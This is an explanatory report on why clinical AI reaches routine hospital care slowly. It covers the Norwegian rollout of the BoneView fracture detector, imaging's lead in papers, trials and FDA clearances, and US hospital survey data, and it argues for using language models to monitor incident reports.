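# Why clinical AI is adopted slowly, why medical imaging led, and the case for monitoring health systems from text

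## What clinical AI is and how a tool reaches routine care

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning or language models in patient care or the work around it. A machine-learning program learns associations from examples, such as thousands of X-rays on which doctors have marked the fractures, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and can then summarise, classify and write as a user instructs. Hospitals now use both, for tasks ranging from finding a broken wrist to drafting a letter.

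Far more clinical AI tools are described in journals than are used in hospitals. Medical imaging took up most of the research for years, and Fayaz-Bakhsh, Tania and colleagues (2026) observe in *What is Implementation Science; and Why It Matters* that the great majority of imaging studies stop at a proof of concept or a test on old images. Some researchers and health officials think the effort would do more good if it went into reading the reports and records that health systems already hold, to find out where care is failing.

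### Four families of tool

Imaging AI analyses scans, X-rays, slides or photographs. BoneView, made by the French company Gleamer, searches X-rays for fractures and draws a box around each suspicious spot. The box has a solid line where the program's confidence is high and a dotted line where it is lower. The doctor sees the box on a copy of the image and makes the diagnosis.

Predictive AI estimates a risk or an outcome. *Artificial intelligence, machine learning and health systems* (Panch, Szolovits and Atun, 2018) lists the prediction of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as one early use. A sepsis model typically takes pulse, temperature and blood results from the electronic health record (EHR), the computer system that holds a hospital's patient records, and calculates a score from them. If the score is above a set level, a nurse or doctor gets an alert.

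Ambient documentation tools draft the clinical note from the speech in a consultation, and the doctor then corrects it. OECD's *AI in healthcare* gives the example of software that transcribes speech into notes while the patient is in the room. These tools are a form of generative AI, which is software that produces new text or other content. Recent surveys have found that more American hospitals have them than have tools that read images.

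Text monitoring is the use of AI to read many documents and report patterns in the quality or safety of care. Swedish health workers must file an incident report whenever an event harmed a patient or could have done so. According to AI Sweden's *Large language models to analyze healthcare incidents* (2026), staff in Region Västmanland file these reports inconsistently, and up to 30% of medication incidents go uncounted. Researchers there used an OpenAI language model to sort the reports by type of error, such as prescribing, dispensing or administration. They had 75,000 anonymised reports, which more than 500 people had classified in their own ways, according to *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*. Pharmacists re-sorted 2,434 of them, discussing disagreements until they reached consensus, and the researchers used this material to write the model's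 instructions. The result is a set of counts, with no advice about any particular patient.

### Two phrases that cause confusion

People use "text-based AI" to mean both ambient documentation and text monitoring. The same language model can do both jobs, but they have little else in common. A documentation tool writes or summarises notes on one patient at a time for the clinician treating that patient, and a wrong dose in a draft can harm the patient the same day. A monitoring tool processes thousands of documents for a manager or regulator. One misfiled report barely changes its totals, but errors that are all in the same direction will mislead everyone who relies on the totals. For example, if a patient receives a double dose of a blood thinner, the documentation tool helps to record it, while the monitoring tool might show that the same thing has happened 40 times in six months, mostly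 on three wards. Evidence that doctors like documentation tools is therefore of almost no use in judging whether monitoring tools work.

"Governance" also has two meanings here. AI governance is the oversight of the tools, which includes checking that a fracture detector is safe, that patient data stay protected, and that somebody notices if performance slips. Health-system governance is the oversight of hospitals and services by managers, regulators and ministries. Panch and colleagues count it, with financing and resource management, among the functions that policy makers adjust to get better care out of a health system, and they describe managing such a system as "in essence a lattice of information processing tasks". On that view, choosing which hospital to inspect is an information processing task, and software that reads complaints might help a regulator do it. Text monitoring serves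 health-system governance, but it also needs AI governance because a regulator who acts on a wrong count can do damage.

### From published study to routine use

Researchers have studied BoneView's introduction in Norwegian hospitals more closely than that of most tools. Severinsen, Silsand and colleagues carried out 65 interviews between 2021 and 2024 at Vestre Viken, a hospital trust that serves about 500,000 people. They did so at the request of Norway's Directorate of Health and reported the work in *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care* (2026).

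Gleamer's evidence included a test in which 24 readers examined 480 cases with and without its BoneView software. According to Innolitics, which republishes American regulatory data, the readers' sensitivity (the share of true cases flagged) rose from 64.8% to 75.2% with BoneView, and their specificity (the share of non-cases correctly left unflagged) rose from 90.6% to 95.6%. They missed about 25 fractures in every 100 instead of 35, and raised fewer false alarms.

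The software on its own has different figures, which depend on the threshold, the level of confidence at which the program draws a box. In the summary that Gleamer filed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sensitivity at the lower threshold is 92.8% and specificity is 81.1%. If 400 of 1,000 adults with a suspected fracture had one, the program would flag 371 of them and miss 29. It would also raise 113 false alarms among the 600 people without a fracture. At the higher threshold, where only solid boxes count, sensitivity is 84.1% and specificity is 93.2%, so false alarms would fall to 41 but missed fractures would rise to 64. Someone has to choose the threshold, because moving it reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

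The share of alarms that are false also depends on how many patients have the condition. If only 50 of the 1,000 people had a fracture, the lower threshold would give about 46 true alarms and 180 false ones. About four in five alarms would be false, even with the same sensitivity and specificity as before.

**Clearance.** Regulators decide whether the manufacturer may sell the tool, and for what purpose. In the European Union a medical device needs a CE mark, which certifies that it meets European rules. For software like BoneView, an independent certifying body assesses the manufacturer's file. AI Time Journal's *FDA Approves AI That Helps Hospitals Reduce Missed Fractures By 29%* dates BoneView's mark to March 2020. In the United States the FDA makes the decision. The database entry *K212365* shows that Gleamer applied in July 2021 and that the agency cleared the product on 1 March 2022,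 214 days later. A year later the FDA extended the clearance to children aged two and over, after Gleamer tested the program on 2,000 more radiographs.

The American clearance covers BoneView only as a reading aid, and the clinician still makes the diagnosis. Clearance also does not establish how a tool will perform in a working clinic. *A Prospective Approach to Integration of AI Fracture Detection Software in Radiographs* points out, using BoneView as its example, that many imaging products gain approval on retrospective evidence, meaning tests on selected sets of past cases.

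**Purchase.** No hospital has to buy a cleared product. Vestre Viken's managers wanted to lead a national pilot, and the trust ran an unusual tender between 2020 and 2022. It invited suppliers with a short proposal, talked at length with each one that qualified, and only then wrote the final purchase document. During the tender, it switched from seeking a single algorithm to choosing a platform from Philips and Blackford, on which it can swap one tool for another without a new tender. Stotles' *Contract award* puts the value at 15 million Norwegian kroner and gives the trust's reason, which was that demanding imaging examinations were growing by 5–10% a year.

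Philips (2023) announced that the agreement could bring AI to 3.8 million people at 30 hospitals. Severinsen and colleagues explain that the other health trusts in the region had an option to buy, so the figure includes hospitals that might never use the AI.

In England more people share the decision. In 2023 NHS England, which leads the English health service, launched a £21 million programme for AI in chest imaging. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) studied the programme in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*. A national framework admitted suppliers that met legal and security requirements. In each regional imaging network, a panel of radiologists, IT specialists and others scored the bids. The hospital trusts then signed the contracts, in some networks through one lead trust. Every trust kept its own procedures for approving safety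 and data protection.

A fracture detector must be connected to a hospital's systems so that it can receive images and return results. Radiology departments store images in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS) and manage requests and reports in a radiology information system. At Vestre Viken, the radiographer takes the X-ray and sends the image to the archive. Software removes the patient's identity and passes the image to a server in Belgium, where the fracture detector, BoneView, analyses it. The system then restores the patient's identity, and the result appears as a traffic-light colour in the radiology information system. The analysis takes one to five minutes, which is a nuisance for someone who handles up to 60 X-rays in a shift.

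At this stage IT departments, lawyers and data-protection staff make the decisions, and their requirements vary considerably between hospitals. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes five British hospitals that tried to connect the same tool for spine fractures. One hospital required a single form and another required nine. Data-protection approval took 5 to 13 months, and the four hospitals that stayed in the project took another 7 to 13 months to analyse a first scan.

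**Local validation** is a test of a model on a hospital's own patients, before or during use. Vestre Viken ran BoneView on 1,600 images at its first hospital and about 300 at the others, and found roughly the sensitivity and specificity the supplier had reported. Interviews had shown that radiologists would not trust the product without such a test. "CE marking and product descriptions are not enough," Severinsen says in the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Five Years That Transformed Patient Flow*.

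Suppliers object to the three-month pilots that many hospitals demand. They told the OECD that their systems perform reliably from one institution to another, and that the pilots add cost and delay. Evidence from breast screening supports local testing. Google's mammography system did well on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. But *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers connected the system at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the incoming data differed enough from the earlier set that the threshold needed resetting. Results can also change with the make of the X-ray machine, as *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports.

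Local testing need not delay a purchase, though. Denmark's Capital Region took part in a comparison of a mammography tool with its own radiologists on 114,421 past screenings. The tool had a sensitivity of 69.7%, against the radiologists' 70.8%, and a specificity of 98.6%, against their 98.1%. Buying and installing the tool then took three months, according to Vejborg (2026).

**Training.** Project teams and department heads decide who learns what, and when. In most of the English networks, suppliers trained a few clinicians as "super users", who then taught their colleagues. Clinicians learned to finish their own assessment before looking at the software's result. Vestre Viken held workshops at each hospital. It involved radiologists early and radiographers late, although radiographers turned out to be the main users.

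All five Vestre Viken sites began using BoneView between August and December 2023. Before then, patients often waited hours in the emergency room for a radiologist to look at their X-rays. Now the radiographer acts on the software's result, sending patients with a positive result to orthopaedics, most of those with a negative result home, and doubtful cases to a radiologist. If the Norwegian settings matched those in the American file, 516 of the 1,000 patients in the example above would have a negative result, and 29 of those 516 would have a fracture. Because the software can miss fractures, radiologists still read every image the next day, and the hospital recalls anyone whose fracture it missed.

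Someone has to keep monitoring a tool after launch. The English programme required figures from each trust before the start and every six months afterwards, and NHS England released the money only once it had the first set. US rules require manufacturers to report adverse events to the FDA. BoneView does not learn from the images it receives in use, and if Gleamer changes it extensively, it needs a new CE mark, so the certifying body must decide again.

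### Three questions

BoneView took three years and nine months to go from its CE mark to use across Vestre Viken. Whether that is slow depends on the comparison and on what counts as use. Fayaz-Bakhsh and colleagues repeat a much-cited average of 17 years between the evidence for a medical innovation and its routine use, and the Norwegian project was quick by that standard. The same paper separates adoption, the initial uptake of a tool, from penetration, its integration within a service, and from sustainability, whether the service keeps it. A hospital with one pilot on one ward has adopted AI only in the loosest sense. Judging whether the adoption of clinical AI lags at all therefore requires knowing whether the figures cover pilots, limited use or full use.

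The second question is why, where a lag exists: weak evidence, money, regulation, old computer systems, distrust, or the plain amount of work involved.

The third question is whether text monitoring would be a better use of the effort. It avoids some of the steps above. A program that sorts incident reports needs no link to an X-ray archive, and AI Sweden notes that in Sweden completed reports are public records, under lighter privacy rules than patient files. But BoneView's result sends a patient home within minutes, while a correct count of medication errors changes nothing until a manager reads it and acts on it in the wards where the errors happen.

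## Publications, trials and approved devices: how far imaging leads

Research articles, registered trials and the FDA's list of authorised devices each give a rough measure of where the effort in clinical AI has gone. Imaging comes first in all three, with about a fifth of articles, 29% of trials and 76% of devices. These shares differ partly because some programs, such as those that read incident reports, often need neither a trial registration nor the FDA's permission, and so don't appear in the trial and device counts.

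### Research publications

*Research on artificial intelligence, machine and deep learning in medicine* covers 29,192 articles from the Web of Science, a large index of academic journals. The researchers sorted the words in the articles' titles by topic. Words related to medical imaging made up 20.75% of those they could assign to a medical topic, ahead of cancer and radiotherapy at 15.2% and health care and public health at 6.72%. Radiology and imaging was also the most common of the index's own subject labels, applying to 5,223 articles, or about 18%. Both figures for imaging are probably too low, since a paper on spotting melanoma in photographs may carry only a dermatology label.

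*Peer Review of “Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare”* cites a count of 23,306 articles for 2023, more than double the number for 2022, and imaging led in publications too.

Research on multimodal models, which take in two or more kinds of data, uses images far more often than free text, meaning notes and reports in ordinary sentences. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (2026) estimates from a sample of such studies that 85% used images, 78% used coded data from patient records, and only about 10% used free text. The sample was small, fewer than 100 studies, but even the top of the margin of error puts free text at only about 15%. Most of these researchers left out free text even though they had chosen to combine sources, and a hospital that holds a patient's scan usually also holds a written report on it.

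Research closer to the work of managers and regulators is scarcer and more recent. Rashidian, Heidarzad-Pahlaviani and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Healthcare Policy*, searched the same index for articles on AI and health policy and kept 347, dating from 2000 to May 2026. Of these, 16 appeared in 2020 and 123 in 2025. Comparing 347 with 29,192 does not give text monitoring's share of the field, because the search required a phrase such as "health policy", which a paper on sorting medication errors might never use, and many of the articles it found concern the regulation of AI.

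### Registered trials

Researchers usually list planned patient studies in a public registry, and most analyses use ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government runs. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, identified 8,532 AI studies there up to the end of April 2026.

Rokach began with a broad keyword search that included loose terms such as "model" and "algorithm". Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, then estimated the probability that each study involved AI. Rokach accepted studies at 95% or above, rejected those at 20% or below, and passed the rest to a second model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Studies that both models rated above 80% were also accepted, and the remainder went to manual review. Claude also labelled each study by data type, specialty, task and four other features, using a few worked examples as a guide.

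The paper does not compare these labels with a human coder's, which would have been useful. Two of the seven features pick out systems that adjust treatment without a doctor approving each change, such as an artificial pancreas, but one yields 184 trials and the other 6. Rokach attributes the difference to inconsistent wording in the registry entries and prefers the larger number.

With that caution, images were the most common of the main data types, with 2,475 trials. Physiological signals such as heart tracings had 1,641, clinical text had 1,219 (14%), and wearable devices had 693. About a third of the trials count under more than one type.

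Trials of language AI are growing fastest, from 246 in 2018 to 2021 to 695 in 2022 to 2025. The yearly number rose from 36 in 2018 to 252 in 2025, when about one in five of the 1,231 new AI trials involved text. Rokach links the increase to the public release of large language models in 2022, and the timing fits. But "clinical text" is a broad category that includes discharge summaries, radiology reports, patients' symptom diaries, the text of insurance claims and scientific papers. No label separates out the monitoring of care quality, which may account for very little of the increase.

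The split by specialty is harder to accept. Ear, nose and throat medicine (ENT) has the most trials, 1,994, followed by oncology with 1,295, cardiology with 750 and neurology with 637. Rokach attributes this to AI for throat endoscopy, cochlear implants and hearing tests. Yet 1,994 equals four-fifths of the number of imaging trials across all specialties, which is a lot for a field of that size. ENT is also missing from the 17 specialties defined in the methods section.

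The paper is also unclear about how trials were labelled by specialty. According to the main text, Claude assigned the labels. According to the supplement, they came from the registry's fields for conditions and keywords, with a keyword search of the study summary in doubtful cases. A careless search for "ent" would also match "patient" and "treatment". Such an error would produce a total like the one reported, but this is only a guess at what happened. Rokach has posted the data, so somebody can check. Until then, the ENT figure is best ignored, as is the paper's claim that ENT and oncology supply nearly 39% of trials because they have large, standardised sets of images.

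Well over half of these studies were trials only in a loose sense, because they could not have changed anyone's care. In 3,259 studies (38%), researchers ran the software on data they already had. In another 1,802 (21%), the software processed live data, but the staff treating the patients could not see the results.

### Devices authorised in the United States

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its September 2026 update. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counts 1,230 of them in radiology, or 76%. Cardiovascular medicine is second with 154, and neurology has 76. According to Mesko, no device on the list uses generative AI or a large language model.

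Radiology's share was once smaller. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) divides the 1,430 devices authorised by the end of 2025 into four periods.

| Period | AI devices authorised | In radiology | Radiology's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 42 | 15 | 35.7% |
| 2016–2019 | 190 | 118 | 62.1% |
| 2020–2022 | 406 | 347 | 85.5% |
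| 2023–2025 | 792 | 614 | 77.5% |

The fall in the last period is too large to be due to chance, but it is modest because radiology kept growing and the few fields that grew faster started from very low numbers. Neurology went from 6 devices to 45, and gastroenterology and urology together went from 4 to 19. Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025), in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found the same shift. Taking measurements from images was still the most common use, but its share was declining. Radiology had 135 of 181 new entries (about 75%) in the first half of 2026, according to the *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy to drug and device companies.

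In these figures, "radiology" means that the FDA's radiology panel led the review, so the category does not exactly match imaging AI. It leaves out programs that read pathology slides, eye photographs or colonoscopy video, which come under other panels. It also includes general software for processing or managing images, which is quite different from a program that finds fractures. Lee and Youn could not tie 465 of the 1,094 radiology devices to any one type of scan because they were general software of this kind. A new version of an old product counts as a new device if it has its own authorisation.

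Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of these devices to a registered prospective trial, one that follows patients forward in time. For radiology the number was 3 out of 1,059, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. Companies bring the devices to market, but universities and other non-profit bodies sponsor 83% of the trials Rokach found. The surge in language-AI trials is therefore weak evidence that language-AI devices will follow.

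### Why images came first

Lee and Youn give several reasons for radiology's early lead, which they call plausible explanations that they cannot test with their data. Most of these reasons look stronger when radiology is compared with free text.

Hospitals began storing scans in a common digital format, called DICOM, in the 1980s and 1990s. A DICOM file contains the image and labelled fields, such as the patient's identity and the machine's settings, so a program written for one hospital's CT scans can at least open another's. Free text has no comparable standard. Wards use their own abbreviations and templates, and a patient's name can appear in any sentence, so it is laborious to remove before researchers share the data.

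Machine learning also needs examples with the right answer attached. A radiologist has already written a report on nearly every scan, so researchers can search the reports for phrases such as "no fracture" and label 100,000 images without anyone looking at the images again. The labels contain mistakes, but they take little work to produce. Nobody writes a second document stating what an incident report was about, so the researchers in Region Västmanland needed pharmacists to re-sort a sample by hand.

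Developments outside radiology fit this account. Lee and Youn note that devices for pathology and colonoscopy appeared after researchers had assembled large labelled collections of slides and video. The shortage of labels is now less of an obstacle for text, because a large language model can sort reports from written instructions with few or no examples. Its users still need some correctly labelled reports to measure how often it is wrong.

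Whether an X-ray shows a broken wrist is a narrow question, and a CT scan or a follow-up visit can usually settle it. That is why Gleamer could state a sensitivity and a specificity for BoneView. Much of what a manager would like to learn from free text can't be settled this way. Two experienced nurses may disagree about whether a fall was preventable, or whether a complaint about a late diagnosis is really about staffing. Some questions about text are narrower, such as whether a drug error happened at prescribing or at administration, and the Swedish project chose one of those for that reason.

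The argument about buyers is weaker. A radiology department runs the image archive, employs many of the likely users and faces the growing workload, so a supplier knows whom to approach. Scanner manufacturers already sell to it. IntuitionLabs credits GE HealthCare with 120 authorisations for radiology AI and Siemens Healthineers with 89, and Lee and Youn found that 93% of the AI devices from large established manufacturers were in radiology, against 72% of those from start-ups. But start-ups still produced 666 of the 1,094 radiology devices, so existing sales relationships cannot fully explain radiology's lead. The idea of a single buyer is also somewhat simplified, since many IT, legal and data-protection staff had a say in the Norwegian and British projects.

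A worse problem for text monitoring is that it may have no obvious buyer. A patient-safety team often handles incident reports, another office handles complaints, and the clinical departments keep the records. A regulator might gain the most from reading all of them together, even though it owns none of them.

Finally, imaging companies had a familiar route through the FDA, the 510(k) pathway. It requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a new clinical trial. This pathway accounts for 96.2% of the devices authorised by the end of 2025. IntuitionLabs dates the first radiology device on the list, ImageChecker, to 1998, so later applicants have had many products to compare theirs with.

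A device that runs on a large language model has no such line of predecessors. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how it should assess the risks of generative AI devices, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. This helps explain why the list contains no language model that advises on patients. It is a poor explanation for the slow progress of text monitoring, because American law does not treat software for hospitals' administrative support as a medical device. A program that counts medication errors for managers would probably fall under that exemption, so its makers would not have to wait for the FDA.

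### What the counts leave out

The number of authorised devices is a poor guide to how much hospitals use them. Lee and Youn report that the FDA had authorised 480 AI devices in radiology by the end of 2022. Yet according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology*, 82% of the surveyed hospitals that used FDA-cleared imaging AI that year had only one or two such products.

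The list is also incomplete, as the FDA acknowledged when it launched it. Staff find devices largely by searching the public summaries of the agency's decisions for AI terms, so they can miss a device if its summary doesn't use those terms. If the FDA has not yet published a summary, it adds the device in a later update, according to its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*. The delay can be considerable. IntuitionLabs notes that the list had 691 devices on 19 October 2023, while the September 2026 version has 807 with decisions up to that date. The most recent totals are therefore likely to rise.

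The omissions are much larger for text tools. Rokach notes that hospitals often introduce language AI as a quality-improvement project, which needs no trial registration, so the 695 trials probably understate how far it has spread. Device counts can also be misleading. More American hospitals now have ambient documentation tools than imaging AI, yet by Mesko's reading the FDA's list contains no generative AI.

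Text monitoring is even harder to see. Suppose an Ohio hospital used a language model to sort its incident reports, found a cluster of drug errors, and changed how the affected wards gave the drug. It would not need to get the software authorised or register the project, and its safety team might never write a paper. The work would then be missing from all three counts, and the only way to learn of it would be to ask the hospital.

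## What surveys of American hospitals and doctors show

Most American hospitals now report using AI, and more of them use it to write notes than to help read images. The best evidence comes from an annual survey of hospitals' computer systems by the American Hospital Association (AHA), a trade body. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed the 2025 responses in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* and found that 81% of hospitals reported using some form of AI.

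The AHA sent the survey to chief executives between April and October 2025 and asked them to pass it to whoever knew most about the hospital's IT. About 55% of general hospitals replied, and Richwine and colleagues used the 2,203 that answered the AI questions and had complete data. They gave extra weight to the kinds of hospital that replied less often, such as small ones. Weighting can't correct for hospitals that replied because they were proud of their AI, so the national figures may be somewhat high.

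Generative AI was in use at 77% of hospitals and predictive AI at 69%. (The article's text gives 66% for predictive AI at one point, but its tables show that 66% is the share of hospitals with both kinds.) Another 12% had only generative AI, and 3% had only predictive AI. The AHA also offered a list of 16 uses, and hospitals with any AI ticked about nine of them on average. These were the most common:

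| Use of AI | Share of hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Ambient documentation | 73% |
| Predicting inpatients' risks, such as sepsis or falls | 70% |
| Identifying high-risk outpatients | 59% |
| Assisting in the interpretation of images | 55% |
| Clinical decision support | 54% |
| Scheduling | 53% |
| Simplifying or automating billing | 53% |
| Suggesting billing codes from the patient's chart | 45% |
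| Drafting messages to patients | 42% |
| Recommending treatments | 41% |

Imaging AI is 18 percentage points behind ambient documentation, which is surprising given how much it dominates the research and the FDA's device list. The survey may well miss some of it. Among hospitals with imaging AI, 73% got it entirely from someone other than their EHR vendor, and the person filling in an IT survey may not know about all of the radiology department's software. The AHA also listed imaging for the first time in 2025, so its surveys can't show whether imaging AI was ever more common than ambient documentation.

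The AHA's definition of AI is broad enough to include statistical formulas that involve no machine learning, such as APACHE IV, a score for how ill an intensive-care patient is. Some of the hospitals in the 69% may have nothing newer than such formulas.

Text monitoring is not among the 16 listed uses, so a hospital that had a language model sort its incident reports could mention it only by writing it in under "other". In 2024 the AHA asked whether hospitals used electronic data to monitor patient safety, but that question covered any method, including a spreadsheet. The main national survey therefore provides almost no information about how common text monitoring is.

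### Did generative AI double in a year?

Richwine and colleagues describe the 77% as more than double the rate in 2024. The earlier figure, 31.5%, comes from *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), which analyzed the previous AHA survey and counted only tools built into the EHR. The 77% also includes tools outside the EHR, so a hospital whose doctors used only a separate note-writing app in both years would have counted as a non-user in 2024 and a user in 2025.

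The share of hospitals with generative AI integrated into the EHR nearly doubled, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. That is remarkably fast for hospitals, but only a little faster than they had expected. In 2024, another 24.7% planned to start within a year, which would have brought the total to about 56%. Richwine and colleagues write that adoption "far exceeded" that projection, but on the comparable measure it exceeded it by about five points.

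In the same comparison, use of predictive AI appears to fall from 71% to 57%. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, from the federal office for health IT (ONC, 2025), reported the 71%, up from 66% in 2023. Losing a fifth of users in a year would be unusual for a technology whose use was rising, so the drop may be due to differences in the questionnaires or the counting.

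| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI integrated with the EHR | 31.5% | 61% |
| Generative AI, integrated or not | not asked | 77% |
| Predictive AI integrated with the EHR, leaving out "don't know" | 71% | not reported |
| Predictive AI integrated with the EHR, counting "don't know" as no | 68.5% | 57% |
| Predictive AI, integrated or not | 76% | 69% |

Two or three points of the 14-point fall come from differences in how hospitals that answered "don't know" were counted. ONC left them out of its calculation, which raises the percentage, while Richwine and colleagues counted them as non-users. Everson and colleagues also counted them as non-users in the 2024 data, and their figures give 68.5% for integrated predictive AI.

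Most of the rest probably comes from the wording. The American Hospital Association's *2024 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) asked whether the hospital used "any machine learning or other predictive models" that showed results in the EHR, or in an app embedded in the EHR or launched from it. The question didn't contain the word AI. The association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) asked about types of "AI integrated into your EHR", then immediately asked a new question about AI that was not integrated.

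The change could have lowered the figure in two ways. Someone whose hospital has used a readmission score for ten years would readily call it a predictive model but might not think of it as AI, despite the definition printed above the question. Respondents in 2025 could also reasonably have put an app that opens from the EHR under "not integrated", though such an app clearly counted in 2024.

Answers about particular uses support this explanation. In 2024, about 92% of hospitals with predictive AI, or roughly 65% of all hospitals, used it to predict inpatients' risks. In 2025, 70% of all hospitals did. The most common use of predictive AI therefore seems to have grown while predictive AI as a whole supposedly declined. Some hospitals also gave inconsistent answers in 2025, when 1,712 reported at least one predictive use but only 1,605 said they had predictive AI. Before weighting, those 1,712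 hospitals made up 78% of the 2025 sample, while 81% of the 2024 sample had any predictive model. This comparison is rough because the lists of uses differed a little between the years, but it leaves very little of the fall to explain.

It also weakens the article's main claim, that generative AI overtook predictive AI in 2025. Generative AI is eight points ahead overall and four points ahead inside the EHR. If the AHA had kept its old wording, predictive AI might still have been ahead inside the EHR. Also, 1,758 hospitals ticked at least one generative use and 1,712 ticked at least one predictive use, so the two are probably about equally common. Even that is striking, because hospitals have had predictive models for decades and large language models became widely available only in late 2022.

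### How the definition decides the ranking

A smaller survey shows how much the measured rate of adoption depends on what counts as use. For *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Poon, Lemak and colleagues (2025) surveyed members of the Scottsdale Institute, a group of 67 non-profit American health systems, in the autumn of 2024. Forty-three systems completed the survey, each giving one response, usually through its chief medical information officer. For each use of AI, they reported no activity, development or piloting, deployment in limited areas, or full deployment.

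| Use of AI | No activity | Developing or piloting | Limited areas | Fully deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient notes | 0% | 40% | 47% | 14% |
| Imaging and radiology | 5% | 5% | 50% | 40% |
| Early detection of sepsis | 12% | 21% | 19% | 48% |

Which use of AI led in American health care that autumn depends on how adoption is measured. If pilots count, ambient notes came first, because all 43 systems were at least developing or trying them. Imaging led among tools deployed in at least part of a system, at 90% against 60% for ambient notes. Sepsis detection had the highest rate of full deployment, at 48%, compared with 40% for imaging and 14% for ambient notes.

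The AHA asks what a hospital "currently" uses and does not separate pilots from routine use. A hospital where six doctors are trying a note-writing tool can give the same answer as one where every doctor has it. Some of the 73% for ambient documentation in 2025 may therefore be pilots, although many of the pilots in the Scottsdale survey a year earlier had probably grown by then.

The American Hospital Association's latest questionnaire (2026) begins to deal with the problem by including follow-up questions about tools in routine use, "not in piloting". These cover algorithms for sepsis, falls, bleeding on head CT scans and collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, as well as AI for billing and discharge summaries. There is no such question about ambient documentation of consultations, even though it is the most common use. The 2026 results will therefore show more clearly how established imaging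 AI is than how established AI note-writing is.

Survey results also depend on which hospitals respond. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) describes a survey by Eliciting Insights, a market research firm, in which 75% of 120 health systems used at least one AI application in 2026, up from 59% in 2025. All 43 systems in the Scottsdale survey had at least a pilot in 2024, and 81% of the AHA's hospitals had AI in 2025. The Scottsdale members are unusually committed. Two-thirds are major teaching systems, and nearly all have revenues above $1 billion a year. Their answers are a good guide to what large, well-funded systems were trying, but not to hospitals in general.

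Poon and colleagues also asked how well the tools were working. Of the health systems that answered, 53% reported a "high degree of success" for clinical documentation (21 of about 40), 38% for predicting patients' risks, and 19% for diagnosis (5 of about 26). With samples this small, the true shares could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 67% for documentation and from 9% to 38% for diagnosis. Documentation probably did get better ratings than diagnosis, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

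The paper goes too far in applying the 19% to imaging, because the health systems rated diagnosis as a whole, including digital pathology and other tools that many had only begun to test. About 14 of the 40 health systems with some imaging activity also gave no usable rating for diagnosis. If all 14 had reported high success, the share doing so would have been almost half.

Executives also judged "success" by their own definitions. In the same survey, 72% put reducing the burden on staff among their top two reasons for using AI, ahead of patient safety and quality at 56%. Note-writing tools are designed to reduce the burden on staff. When health systems measured results, 74% always checked how much staff used a tool, and only 17% always checked its effect on health disparities. A fracture detector that catches a few more fractures a month would be hard to recognise as a success by these standards,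 since nobody sees the fractures a doctor would have missed without it. The ratings show that executives were happier with documentation tools, but they do not show whether those tools helped patients more.

Neither the AHA nor Poon and colleagues listed analyzing incident reports or complaints. The nearest item in Poon's survey was extracting data from records for clinical registries, the databases that track how patients with a given condition fare. More than half the health systems were developing or piloting this, but only five of 42 had deployed it anywhere. Health systems were thus already using language models to read records for purposes beyond the care of one patient, though almost entirely in pilots.

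### Which hospitals lag

Adoption is uneven, and the pattern is similar from year to year. In 2024, according to ONC, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. The share was 96% among hospitals with 400 beds or more and 59% among those with fewer than 100. Among hospitals using the leading EHR, made by Epic, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of all others.

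These gaps overlap because small hospitals are also more likely to be independent. To separate them, Richwine and colleagues used the 2025 data to estimate a marginal effect for each characteristic. This is the percentage-point difference in the likelihood of using AI between hospitals that differ in that characteristic but are alike in the others measured. If an independent hospital had a 60% chance of using predictive AI, an otherwise similar hospital in a system would have about an 84% chance.

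| Comparison | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| In a hospital system, against independent | +24.4 | +16.3 |
| Epic EHR, against any other | +21.0 | +20.2 |
| 400 beds or more, against fewer than 100 | +13.8 | +8.6 |
| Operating margin in the top fifth, against the rest | +12.9 | +10.6 |
| Non-profit, against government-owned | +8.2 | +5.1 |
| Area among the most deprived fifth, against the rest | −6.0 | −5.5 |
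| Critical access hospital, against others | −8.2 | −3.1 (may be chance) |
| Urban, against rural | −0.2 (may be chance) | −1.8 (may be chance) |

Membership in a hospital system and the choice of EHR vendor matter most for AI adoption. A system can spread the cost of lawyers, data specialists and negotiations over many hospitals. An EHR vendor can add a new tool to a screen that doctors already have open, so the hospital avoids much of the integration work that delayed the British spine-fracture project. In 2025, hospitals that used AI from their EHR vendor reported about 2.5 more uses of AI than similar hospitals that used AI only from other sources. Among those that used AI to draft messages to patients, 77% relied entirely on the vendor's tool.

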